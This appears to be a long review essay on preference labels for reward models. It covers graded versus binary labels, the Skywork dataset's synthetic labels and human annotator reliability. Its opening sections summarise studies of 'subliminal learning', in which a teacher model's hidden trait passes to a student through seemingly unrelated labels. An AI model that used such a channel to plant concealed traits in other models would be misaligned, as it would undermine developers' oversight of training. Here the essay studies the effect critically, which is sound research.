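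In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found exceptions with small models, where the effect passed between different architectures but was much weaker. They compared each student with control students whose teachers lacked the preference for the target animal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among these was 35 percentage points. When the architectures differed, 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

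Tang and colleagues also compared hard labels, the numbers the teacher wrote, with soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for each next word or word fragment in texts the student wrote. Soft labels transferred the preference more consistently and with less training. But these soft labels contain about 50,000 probabilities at each position in the text, one for each entry in the teacher's vocabulary. A preference label is one number for two whole responses, so the result may not apply to it.

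*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested a channel closer to reward learning. The student wrote lists of numbers itself, and a judge only chose which list was better. The judge was another copy of the student's model, instructed to love cats, lions or pandas. For each prompt, the researchers paired the list whose likelihood rose most under that instruction with the one whose likelihood rose least. They trained the student on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, and trained another student on the same pairs with the labels reversed.

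The first student gave the target animal a higher probability than the second did on 82% of test questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, the last being about what chance would give. The signal became unreliable when the judge chose between two lists by answering in text, as an ordinary AI judge would. With a judge that had only the instruction to love the animal, the student trained on reversed labels showed the stronger preference for all three animals. The main design was also unusually favourable to transfer, because subtracting the judge's neutral likelihood isolates its bias from everything else that affects its choices.

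Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, left out that subtraction. Their students wrote invented syllables or numbers and learned from a judge's full scores through a common reinforcement learning method, which compares several attempts at the same prompt. Kim and Choi found transfer in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of text and pair of animals. The signals were fairly mundane, with judges of syllables favouring strings that shared letters with their animal's name and judges of numbers favouring larger or smaller ones. The effects were also small, and in several of the successful cases the relative likelihood of the two animals' names shifted by between 4% and 18% while the student's choices barely changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from another model family, because those judges favoured strings that didn't move the student toward the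 animal.

Others doubt that the phenomenon is robust. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of training that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The effect was strongest for corrections of intermediate size and disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of the test differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer with all weights trained, but in a model with 160 million parameters, while Nief and colleagues worked mainly with models of four and seven billion. Liu and colleagues trained all the weights of their student reward models, so the evidence from the larger models suggests that their risk from this effect was lower.

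None of these experiments trained a student reward model on a teacher reward model's scores. They make it plausible that labels can transmit more than the teacher's judgment of the responses, especially between closely related models, but they don't estimate how much this would distort a reward learning study. The biases that Christian and colleagues found are a more immediate concern because they appear in the reward models' own scores, which would be used as the labels.

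### Students that outperform their teachers

A student doesn't inherit every error in its labels, so it can be more accurate than they are. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the plain 0/1 labels are expected to contradict the teacher, yet the students trained on them picked the better response in about 93% of held-out pairs. Random errors on similar pairs point in different directions, so a student that fits a single function to all the pairs averages out much of the noise. Averaging doesn't remove a preference that the teacher applies every time, because the student learns it like any other pattern in the data.

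*Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) reports that earlier studies found a student can match or outperform a teacher of the same capacity. Hinton and colleagues nearly matched the teacher with a much smaller student. Their ensemble of ten speech networks classified 61.1% of sound segments correctly, and a single network distilled from it reached 60.8%, compared with 58.9% for the same network trained on ordinary labels.

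When softer labels produce a better reward model, part of the improvement may come from the softness itself rather than from the teacher's knowledge. *Self-Knowledge Distillation* points out that label smoothing, a common way to reduce overfitting, is equivalent to distillation from a teacher that gives every answer the same probability. For instance, smoothing might turn a preference label of 1 into 0.95, so that the loss no longer favours ever larger reward differences. A student can benefit from this even though the imaginary teacher knows nothing about the responses.

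In speech recognition, researchers can tell when a student outperforms its teacher because they have correct answers that don't depend on the teacher's predictions. A preference study that treats the teacher's score as the true measure of quality has no such answers, so any disagreement with the teacher counts as the student's mistake, even when people would have agreed with the student.

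## The ordinal feedback experiment and what it tests

Liu and colleagues tested their theory by training students on one teacher's labels and evaluating them on two sets of response pairs. One was a held-out sample of the pairs they had relabelled. The other was RewardBench, a public benchmark in which a reward model has to give the better response in each pair the higher score. RewardBench's labels did not come from the teacher, so a student can in principle disagree with the teacher there and be right.

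### Four kinds of label

The pairs came from the public Skywork collection, which has 77,016 of them. For each run the researchers set aside 1,024 pairs at random and trained on the rest. They gave two reasons for choosing their teacher, Skywork's reward model with 27 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on exactly these pairs, so none would be unfamiliar to it, and it led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. The students were a Llama model with one billion parameters and a Gemma model with two billion. Each learned from plain choices, three grades, five grades or soft labels, with five runs for every combination. Average accuracies in the November 2024 preprint were:

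| Labels | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Soft label | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On RewardBench, soft labels beat plain choices by 5.3 points for Llama and 4.6 for Gemma, while the standard deviation between runs was about one point at most. Adding a tie brought 66% of the total gain for Llama and 75% for Gemma. Going from three grades to five added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing measurable for Gemma. Label noise would produce roughly this pattern, since the tie grade removes about 70% of the variance in a plain choice for a pair with z = 0.7.

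The results on held-out pairs are less convincing. The gap between soft labels and plain choices was 0.5 points for Llama and 0.3 for Gemma, or about five and three pairs in 1,024. Gemma students trained on plain choices varied by more than 0.3 points from run to run. This is awkward for the theory because the complexity theorem and its bound concern new pairs of the same kind as the training pairs. The large differences appeared on RewardBench, which the theorem doesn't cover.

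The set-up may have favoured the soft labels, because the researchers chose the learning rate, batch size and warm-up period by how well students did with soft labels, then used those settings for every label type. Students trained on noisier labels might have done better with gentler training.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the comparison for Llama with the hinge loss, which stops penalizing a correctly ordered pair once the gap between its rewards passes a set margin. The order of the four label types was the same, but the spread on RewardBench shrank to 2.2 points (75.8% to 78.0%), and some neighbouring results differed by no more than the variation between runs. With this loss, the ideal gap for any label above 0.5 is the margin, whether the label is 0.6 or 0.9. The ideal student therefore learns which response the teacher prefers but not how strongly. The unchanged order suggests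 that part of the benefit of finer labels comes from having fewer misleading ones.

In the abstract of the ICML 2025 version, Liu and colleagues make the same experimental claims as in the preprint and do not mention human annotators.

### Replacing choices with ties

A further experiment varied the share of ties. Every student got 32,768 pairs, so adding ties meant removing pairs with a clear winner.

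| Share of ties | Llama, held-out pairs | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out pairs | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Students trained only on ties failed, as one would expect, since a reward model that gives every response the same score fits such data perfectly. Liu and colleagues conclude that a certain proportion of ties helps. On the held-out pairs, all six mixtures beat the students trained without ties, but on RewardBench three did better and three did worse. The best share of ties was 75% for Llama and 25% for Gemma, and the standard deviation between runs reached 1.8 points, so the RewardBench results don't support a general benefit.

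The results do show that ties carry information. With 75% ties, only 8,192 pairs had a winner, yet Llama's RewardBench accuracy didn't fall and Gemma's fell by less than a point. The experiment didn't test the choice that developers who collect ties usually face, which is whether to keep them or train only on the remaining pairs. Liu and colleagues argue that discarding ties would do worse than their 0% condition because it leaves fewer pairs.

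Ties had a clearer effect on confidence. A student that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 against the teacher's probabilities. The Gemma student's loss was 6.48 without ties and 0.60 with 25% ties. The loss without ties was so high because training on labels of 0 and 1 always favors a larger gap. These losses are hard to compare with those of the four-label experiment, because the two experiments probably measured loss differently. Llama's loss fell to 0.33 with 25% ties, while students trained directly on soft labels in the four-label experiment never got below 0.57.

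### The missing baseline

The plain choices in the four-label experiment were sampled from the teacher's probabilities, so roughly one in four, or 19,000 of the 76,000 used in training, would have favored the response the teacher scored lower. None of the four conditions used the dataset's original labels.

Those labels would have been much cleaner. Liu and colleagues note in their appendix that the teacher's probability for the chosen response is never below one half, so if "chosen" has its usual meaning, the teacher agreed with the original label on every pair. A developer who downloaded the collection would train on the original labels, so the five-point gain is measured against a baseline that few people would use with this dataset.

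The tie experiment gives a hint of how well the original labels might have worked. Random rounding to the nearest grades never gives a 1 to the response that the teacher scores lower, so none of the pairs with a winner in that experiment were reversed. Students trained on 32,768 of these pairs scored 76.6% and 83.2% on RewardBench, compared with 76.7% and 82.4% for students trained on more than twice as many sampled choices. The comparison isn't fair because a pair is more likely to have a winner when the teacher's preference is strong, but it suggests that the full dataset with its original labels would have beaten the sampled baseline and narrowed the gap to the soft labels.

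There is still a reasonable case for the sampled baseline. If z is the share of people who prefer the first response, a person drawn at random will prefer the second with probability 1 − z, so a dataset with one opinion per pair will contain some labels that reverse the majority preference. On this view, the original Skywork labels are unrealistically clean. The realistic number of reversals then depends on the choice of temperature.

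### Who labelled the Skywork pairs

The original labels are mostly synthetic too. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, describe how they assembled the collection from existing public datasets. (They are a different group from the one behind the ordinal feedback study.) Their first version had 81,973 pairs. They then removed about 5,000 whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench, all from a part called Magpie Ultra, which leaves approximately these proportions:

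| Part | Pairs | Share | How the pair got its winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 54,600 | 71% | A reward model called ArmoRM scored five responses, and the highest-scoring beat the lowest-scoring |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 11% | GPT-4 judged the pair |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People rated each response, and the one they rated more helpful won |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 9% | A rule favoured refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones |

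*Skywork-Reward* lists people as the annotators of WildGuardMix, but its developers used only that dataset's labels for whether a request was harmful and whether the response refused it. People therefore contributed to at most 18% of the labels and judged helpfulness in only 9%. No person compared two responses and chose between them in any part of the collection.

For most pairs, then, the students' labels were two steps removed from any human judgment behind ArmoRM, because ArmoRM's preferences trained the teacher and the teacher's scores relabelled the pairs. The Skywork developers found that ArmoRM often rated responses from a model with 8 billion parameters above those from models with 70 billion, and attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM. Before selecting pairs, they subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores and 0.05 from those of one of the larger models.

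The way the developers built the collection may also explain why label type mattered so little on the held-out pairs. The best and worst of five responses are usually easy to tell apart, and from WildGuardMix the developers kept only pairs that an earlier version of their reward model ranked correctly. Every student gets about 94% of the held-out pairs right, so better labels could raise accuracy only a little.

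The teacher had also trained on the pairs that Liu and colleagues held out from the students' training, so the held-out test shows how well a student reproduces preferences that the teacher learned from the same collection. Training on these pairs had pushed the teacher's scores for chosen and rejected responses apart, which may be one reason its probabilities were so close to 1 before the researchers raised the temperature.

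### What follows from the result

According to the theory, finer labels train better reward models if the labels are unbiased. Random rounding guarantees that the experiment's labels are unbiased, so the experiment tests only whether finer ones then train better reward models. It can't show whether people's labels are unbiased, because no possible result would have been evidence that they are biased.

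Liu and colleagues' proposed guideline for annotators puts "slightly better" at 75%, the five-grade scale in their experiment puts the corresponding grade at 0.8, and their lay summary for the conference puts the phrase at 60%. Any of these numbers would work in an experiment with a teacher, because the rounding probabilities adjust to whichever one the designer picks. Human annotators' use of "slightly better" does not adjust in this way, so it remains open which number fits their ratings.

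Knowledge distillation should produce the same ranking of label types even if the teacher's labels don't reflect human preferences. For example, if a teacher always scored the longer response higher, its finer labels would still be less noisy, so students trained on them should get better at predicting which response is longer. Held-out accuracy measured against that teacher would then rise in the same order as in the published table.

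RewardBench is the best answer to this objection, since students of a teacher that favors long responses would presumably do badly on it. The students' improvement on RewardBench shows that they learned something useful beyond the teacher's quirks. But the researchers had picked a teacher that agrees with RewardBench almost everywhere. *Skywork-Reward* reports that the 27-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on the benchmark after the clean-up, so a student that moves closer to this teacher will nearly always move closer to the benchmark's labels. The cleaned collection also still had prompts that shared a long run of words with 460 RewardBench prompts. This overlap probably doesn't explain the differences between label types, because all of the students trained on the same collection, and when the developers removed every matching pair and retrained, their models' scores hardly changed.

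The same teacher looks weaker on PPE-Preference, another benchmark of response pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that the version trained before the clean-up scored 93.8% on RewardBench but only 56.6% on PPE-Preference, where guessing would give 50% and GPT-4o scored 67.1%. A student would gain much less on a benchmark like PPE-Preference by copying the teacher more faithfully.

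The design is a defensible and perhaps unavoidable way to test the theorem. The test requires a known z for each pair and an average label that stays fixed while only the grades change, and no human study could provide that control.

The advice to annotators needs different evidence, some of which could have come from the human grades in HelpSteer2. Liu and colleagues consulted those grades when choosing the temperature but didn't train a student on them.

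### Grades that people gave

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, did train on them. They used HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, in which people graded each pair from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They object to assigning each grade a fixed probability, such as 0.75 for "slightly better", because nothing in the data justifies the number. Their alternative is a standard statistical model for ordered categories. It places thresholds ζ along the scale of reward differences and learns them together with the rewards:

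P(grade at or below k) = σ(ζₖ − d)

Here d is the reward of the first response minus that of the second. The probability of a particular grade is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula. Suppose there are three grades, with thresholds at −1 and 1. When the rewards are equal, the annotator says "tied" 46% of the time. When d = 2, the annotator says "better" 73% of the time, "tied" 22% and "worse" 5%.

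An annotator who behaved like this would violate marginal unbiasedness, because the average label would change when a tie became available. With the grades counted as 1, 0.5 and 0, the average label at d = 2 is 0.84. If the researchers removed the tie option and put a single threshold at zero, the average would be σ(2), or 0.88. The model is a conventional account of how people use rating scales, so Liu and colleagues' assumption excludes some quite ordinary behaviour, though this doesn't prove that people actually violate it.

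Afsharrad and colleagues compared their method against fixed probabilities using three language models and the two datasets. Learned thresholds, constrained to be symmetric around zero, had the higher RewardBench average in five of the six combinations, by between 0.2 and 12.1 points, and trailed by 3.9 points in the sixth. However, simply giving strong preferences more weight in the loss scored highest of all the methods in both combinations that used the Mistral model. The tables don't show variation between runs, so the smaller differences may mean little.

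Afsharrad and colleagues' closest counterpart to the four-label experiment compared the ordinal method with ordinary Bradley-Terry training on HelpSteer2. The student that learned from human grades made 282 errors on RewardBench, and the student trained with Bradley-Terry made 433. This is evidence from human ratings that grades help, but it comes from a single model and dataset, and the loss function changed along with the labels. They also report that the average reward gap in the wrong direction fell by 87%. This result is harder to interpret, because shrinking all of a model's rewards would also reduce the gap without correcting any errors.

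Human grades were difficult to predict. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the new method matched the human grade exactly 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. But it coped well with consistent misuse of the scale. When the researchers moved every training label by one grade, the RewardBench average stayed between 81% and 85%, compared with 84% for the original labels. Unlike fixed probabilities, learned thresholds can adjust to annotators who use "slightly better" too freely.

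*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses "ordinal" in a different sense. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and the probability that one response beats another is the probability that its rating is higher. The training labels can still be plain choices between responses, and most of the 130,000 pairs came from the Skywork collection and UltraFeedback. With a 32-billion-parameter model, switching back to the Bradley-Terry loss lowered scores by between 1.1 and 2.1 points across the benchmarks. This result is evidence for a different kind of reward model, but it provides little evidence on whether annotators should have more options.

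The paper also adds a grade of good, normal or bad to each response. For general questions, an AI system assigned the grades and people made simple corrections. Adding these grades raised accuracy on both PPE benchmarks but lowered it on RewardBench for all four model sizes, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The researchers suspect noise in the AI system's grades. For role-playing conversations, they used finer manual annotation, and the grades improved every measure. The overall score rose from 64.3% to 65.4% with role-play data alone and from 68.1% to 70.2% with general data added. The two results are not directly comparable, because the role-play test was the researchers' own and used the same three grades as the training data. Even so, adding grades helped more consistently in this paper when people assigned them with care than when a model supplied most of them.

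## What human ratings contain that a teacher's labels leave out

The labelling rules described so far mostly rely on five assumptions about raters: they have a settled preference for every pair, they all vary around one shared probability, offering them more grades doesn't change the average label, their mistakes depend only on the gap between the two scores, and each judgment is independent of the others. Testing these assumptions requires data from people, because in experiments with a teacher reward model, the teacher or the labelling rule makes them true.

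### A settled preference for every pair

People often change their minds about which of two responses is better, whereas a teacher reward model gives the pair the same two scores every time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for pairs they had first marked "much better" and 59% for those marked "slightly better".

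These reversals don't necessarily contradict the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as the toss of a weighted coin. If a person picks one response with probability p each time, two answers match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 0.68 when p = 0.8. By the same formula, "slightly better" corresponds to a p of about 0.71 and "much better" to about 0.85. The first figure is close to the 75% that Liu and colleagues propose for "slightly better". But it comes from only 29 pairs, and it describes how often one person repeats an answer, not how many people agree with it.

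Some judgments are steadier than preferences. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated the same pairs much later in the opposite order. They gave exactly the same grade in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the aspect of similarity. Similarity may be easier to judge than preference.

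*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) raises doubts about how well people know their own choices. In its experiment, 50 people picked the better of two responses and then explained why. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them that they had chosen it. Participants missed 91% of the swaps, and some justified their supposed choice with details from the rejected response. A sensible written explanation is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. The result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, since the explanation page never showed the two responses side by side and people may forget unfamiliar text quickly.

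### Do annotators have preferences to report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should ask whether people's answers reflect genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse. Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion and answered anyway.

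Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into genuine preferences and three other categories. A "non-attitude" is an answer from someone with no preference. A "constructed preference" is one formed on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. A "measurement artifact" comes from a fault in the process, such as a misunderstood task. The researchers recommend training on genuine preferences, excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, asking better questions where people construct preferences, and fixing the task where it causes artifacts. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

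Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a good noise model can describe many constructed preferences. For example, if someone picks the first response in 75% of contexts, a label of 0.75 describes their weak preference well. But they argue that the same model can't be used to distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from answers that follow the wording or order of the options. Teacher labels have the same problem, because a teacher always produces a score. Even a label of 0.5 could represent indifference, an evenly divided population or people with no opinion.

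Their data support the argument less well. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, they found 136 pairs of closely matching exchanges that the same annotator had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. But only 65 of the pairs had identical prompts and responses, and only 44 also came from the same model. The researchers classified 25 of those 44 as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that this can't show how common non-attitudes are, because they selected only inconsistent cases. They also describe PRISM's scores as holistic ratings of full conversations, so some identical exchanges may have followed different earlier messages.

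The overall rate of inconsistency is also unclear. Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistency in 20% of 683 candidate pairs in the main text and in 55% of 43,933 pairs in an appendix, using the same similarity threshold for both.

Ghafouri and colleagues' most prominent result comes from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Filtering out inconsistent annotators reportedly reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with how much they varied within random sets of prompts. However, prompts on the same theme can differ in severity, so a person who rates a mild prompt at 40 and a severe one at 95 counts as less consistent than someone who rates both at 95. This may partly explain why the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings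 13 points higher on average.

The researchers counted reversals by repeatedly drawing panels of five annotators. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the panels came from the more consistent half of the annotators and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The published figure of 18.6% may combine both counts, because the total of 28 is roughly that share of 150 prompts, while 17 is that share of only about 91. Panels from a random half would probably also reverse some close verdicts, and would have made a useful comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way produces a better reward model.

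### One probability for everyone

A teacher's label of 0.6 in favour of the first response in a pair could describe two different groups of people. In one, each person would choose that response 60% of the time. In the other, 60% of people would always choose it and the rest never would. Two people picked at random would agree 52% of the time in either group. Asking each person twice would distinguish the groups, since a person's two answers would match 52% of the time in the first and always in the second. A human dataset with only one answer per pair can't distinguish them either.

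There is good evidence that some disagreement is lasting. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), three annotators judged 160 response pairs from Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of human choices. When the annotators disagreed, the researchers attributed only 2% of cases to mistakes in the original labels. In 28%, the question was a matter of taste, such as where to travel. In 29%, the annotators used different criteria. For example, some preferred a direct answer and others a follow-up question. In 37%, they saw the same faults but differed on how serious they were.

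Groups of raters can also differ. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues describe a study in which researchers and freelance workers chose the best of four texts. The two groups agreed 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries. Part of this disagreement was ordinary variation between individuals, since the researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of a small subset. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could answer consistently, so repeating questions wouldn't reveal the difference.

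A preference can also depend on who asked the question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested existing Skywork-Reward-V2 models, successors to the one that Liu and colleagues used as their teacher. The models had access to the participants' stored facts but predicted their clear preferences only 58.8% of the time on average. They also favoured the personalized answer much more often than the participants did. If "much better" corresponds to a p of 0.85, as estimated above, a perfect predictor would be right about 85% of the time, so the participants' inconsistency can't explain most of the models' errors.

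### More grades, same average

The form of a question can change people's answers. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people rated responses individually and, separately, ranked them against each other. The two methods disagreed in 58% of comparisons. Some of this disagreement may come from equal ratings, which can't match a clear choice. The format also affected which training method appeared better. When people ranked the systems' responses, a system trained on rankings led the base model by 11.2 percentage points, and one trained on ratings led by 5.3. When people rated the responses, the system trained on rankings led by 4 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.

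GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and rankings disagreed in 59.4% of comparisons, slightly more often than people's, so a prompted language model can also be inconsistent. A teacher reward model's ratings and choices agree because they come from the same scores.

Liu and colleagues' assumption of marginal unbiasedness requires the average label to stay the same whichever grades annotators can use. To see what happens when it fails, suppose that 60% of people prefer the first response, but every annotator marks it "slightly better", which the researchers code as 0.75. The average label is 0.75 whether they ask one annotator or a thousand, and its squared bias is

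(0.75 − 0.6)² = 0.0225

Unbiased plain votes average 0.6. The average of n independent votes has a variance of

0.6 × 0.4 / n = 0.24 / n

which is 0.024 for ten votes and 0.0218 for eleven. From eleven votes on, plain choices estimate the true share better than any number of graded labels.

Most datasets have only one label per pair, and a single graded label would still be closer to 0.6 than a single vote. But a student averages over many similar pairs, which removes much of the noise in plain votes but leaves the bias in the graded labels. A student that fitted the graded labels would learn a reward gap of 1.10 instead of 0.41. It would still rank the two responses correctly, so an accuracy test could miss the error.

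This problem can't appear when the teacher rounds without bias. With grades at 0.5 and 0.75, random rounding turns z = 0.6 into 0.75 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in 60%. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.015, one-sixteenth that of a plain vote. In this experiment, the finer scale therefore does better no matter how many labels the researchers collect.

People also use the same scale differently. One annotator may say "slightly better" when 60% of people would agree, and another when 90% would, so even Afsharrad and colleagues' learned thresholds would need separate values for each person.

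### Errors that depend only on the score gap

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two equally good responses should each win half the time. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned its position as a reason. Researchers can partly correct for this position bias by randomizing the order of responses, but fatigue, distraction and misunderstanding can also cause errors, however far apart the responses' scores are. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues found no study that measured fatigue in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

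A prompt's wording is another possible source of error. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording, and 16.7% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and one of the three pairs is doubtful. Both of its prompts ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but one adds "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps". Under criteria the researchers use elsewhere, a stated safety purpose is a reason to rate a prompt less harmful. They also ran a small survey in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave inconsistent ratings.

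Annotators can also make careless errors on easy pairs. In one Anthropic-HH example, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original annotator preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. In the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes on pairs like this should be rare.

The effect of label errors depends on which pairs contain them. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set, reversing labels on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing them on the pairs with the largest gaps left it largely intact. These errors were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show which pattern human errors follow.

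### Independent judgments

The comparison between eleven plain votes and a biased grade assumed independent votes. If every two votes have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

0.24 × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

which never falls below 0.24ρ. With a correlation of only 0.1, the minimum is 0.024. No number of plain votes would then beat the biased grade, with its squared error of 0.0225.

Annotators' errors can be correlated when everyone sees the responses in the same order, or when many people misunderstand an instruction in the same way. One person's judgments can also affect one another. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues mention "straightlining", in which a tired or unmotivated person keeps picking the same option. The studies they surveyed generally used fewer than 20 annotators, so one person's habits could affect a large part of a dataset. Wu cites evidence that when people chose between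 faces and their choices were secretly swapped, the swap influenced their later choices. Random rounding has none of these effects because it draws each label independently, although the teacher's own errors can still follow a pattern.

### When people and reward models disagree

Yeh and colleagues used eight gold reward models to check the human labels in Anthropic-HH. They took them from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard and counted how many agreed with each label:

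| Reward models that agreed with the human label | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1–3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4–7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Yeh and colleagues report that more than 25% of the dataset has low or no agreement with the reward models, which they consider a sign of unreliable human feedback. Low agreement and no agreement need different interpretations. If eight models picked winners by independent coin tosses, between one and three would agree with the human label 36% of the time, so low agreement is unsurprising for pairs with no clear winner. All eight would disagree with the label only 0.4% of the time, so unanimous disagreement needs another explanation, either a mistake by the annotator or a bias that the models share.

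The new annotations suggest that human error is the better explanation for the unanimous group. In most of the pairs sampled from it, the three annotators preferred the response that the original annotator had rejected. Where their majority contradicted the original label, Yeh and colleagues judged 64% of cases to be plain mistakes. That percentage is based on fewer than 40 pairs, because the sample had only 40 and some of them didn't have a majority against the original label.

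A different problem was that the new annotators judged both responses to be bad in many harmlessness pairs. Both might explain how to cheat in an exam, for instance. The new annotators could answer "both are bad", but the original annotators and the reward models had no such option, so their disagreement doesn't show that either was unreliable. Yeh and colleagues recommend offering the option when collecting feedback.

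Models can also agree because they resemble one another. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared human and AI judgments of research ideas. Two AI judges gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people. Two judges rarely preferred opposite ideas, whether they were AI (7%) or human (10%), so much of the difference came from ties. The AI judges were prompted language models, but reward models trained on similar data could agree for similar reasons.

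Models tend to disagree with people on the same tasks where people disagree with one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 studies, measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the seven more reliable tasks, agreement among people was 0.61, and agreement between people and all but the oldest model ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, agreement among people was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

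A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another simply by giving the majority answer. If 70% of people prefer the first of two responses, two random people agree 58% of the time, while a model that always picks the first response agrees with a random person 70% of the time. But the model's answers don't show that 30% of people preferred the second response.

Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the dataset by reversing the labels that all eight reward models had contradicted and removing harmlessness pairs with low agreement. GPT-4o rated a model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. The model trained on the cleaned data also predicted preferences with 83% accuracy, compared with 72% for the other model, but each was tested on its own version of the dataset. No people compared the two models' responses,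 so the results show that cleaning moved the model closer to other models' preferences, but are weaker evidence that people would prefer it too.

### Measuring how strongly people prefer

Researchers can measure preference strength by the gap between a teacher's scores, but for people they have to look for other signs of it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested three: how quickly annotators answered, whether they called their preference slight or clear, and how many other annotators agreed. A quick answer often indicates a strong preference, but some people are slower than others. The method therefore compares response times only when they come from the same annotator, and it uses their order, not their exact lengths.

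For two comparisons by the same person, let s₁ be the reward gap in favour of the chosen response where the preference seems stronger, and s₂ the gap where it seems weaker. Training maximizes

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

This favours positive gaps for both preferences and a larger gap for the stronger one. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry probability, σ(s).

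Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues first tried the method on simulated people whose response times depended on the difference in reward. It matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. They then used MultiPref, a dataset with four human annotations per pair, and response times didn't help. They suspect that MultiPref's annotators took longer because they also had to rate and justify their choices, which would hide the link between response time and strength of preference. A simulation that omitted those extra tasks couldn't have predicted this failure.

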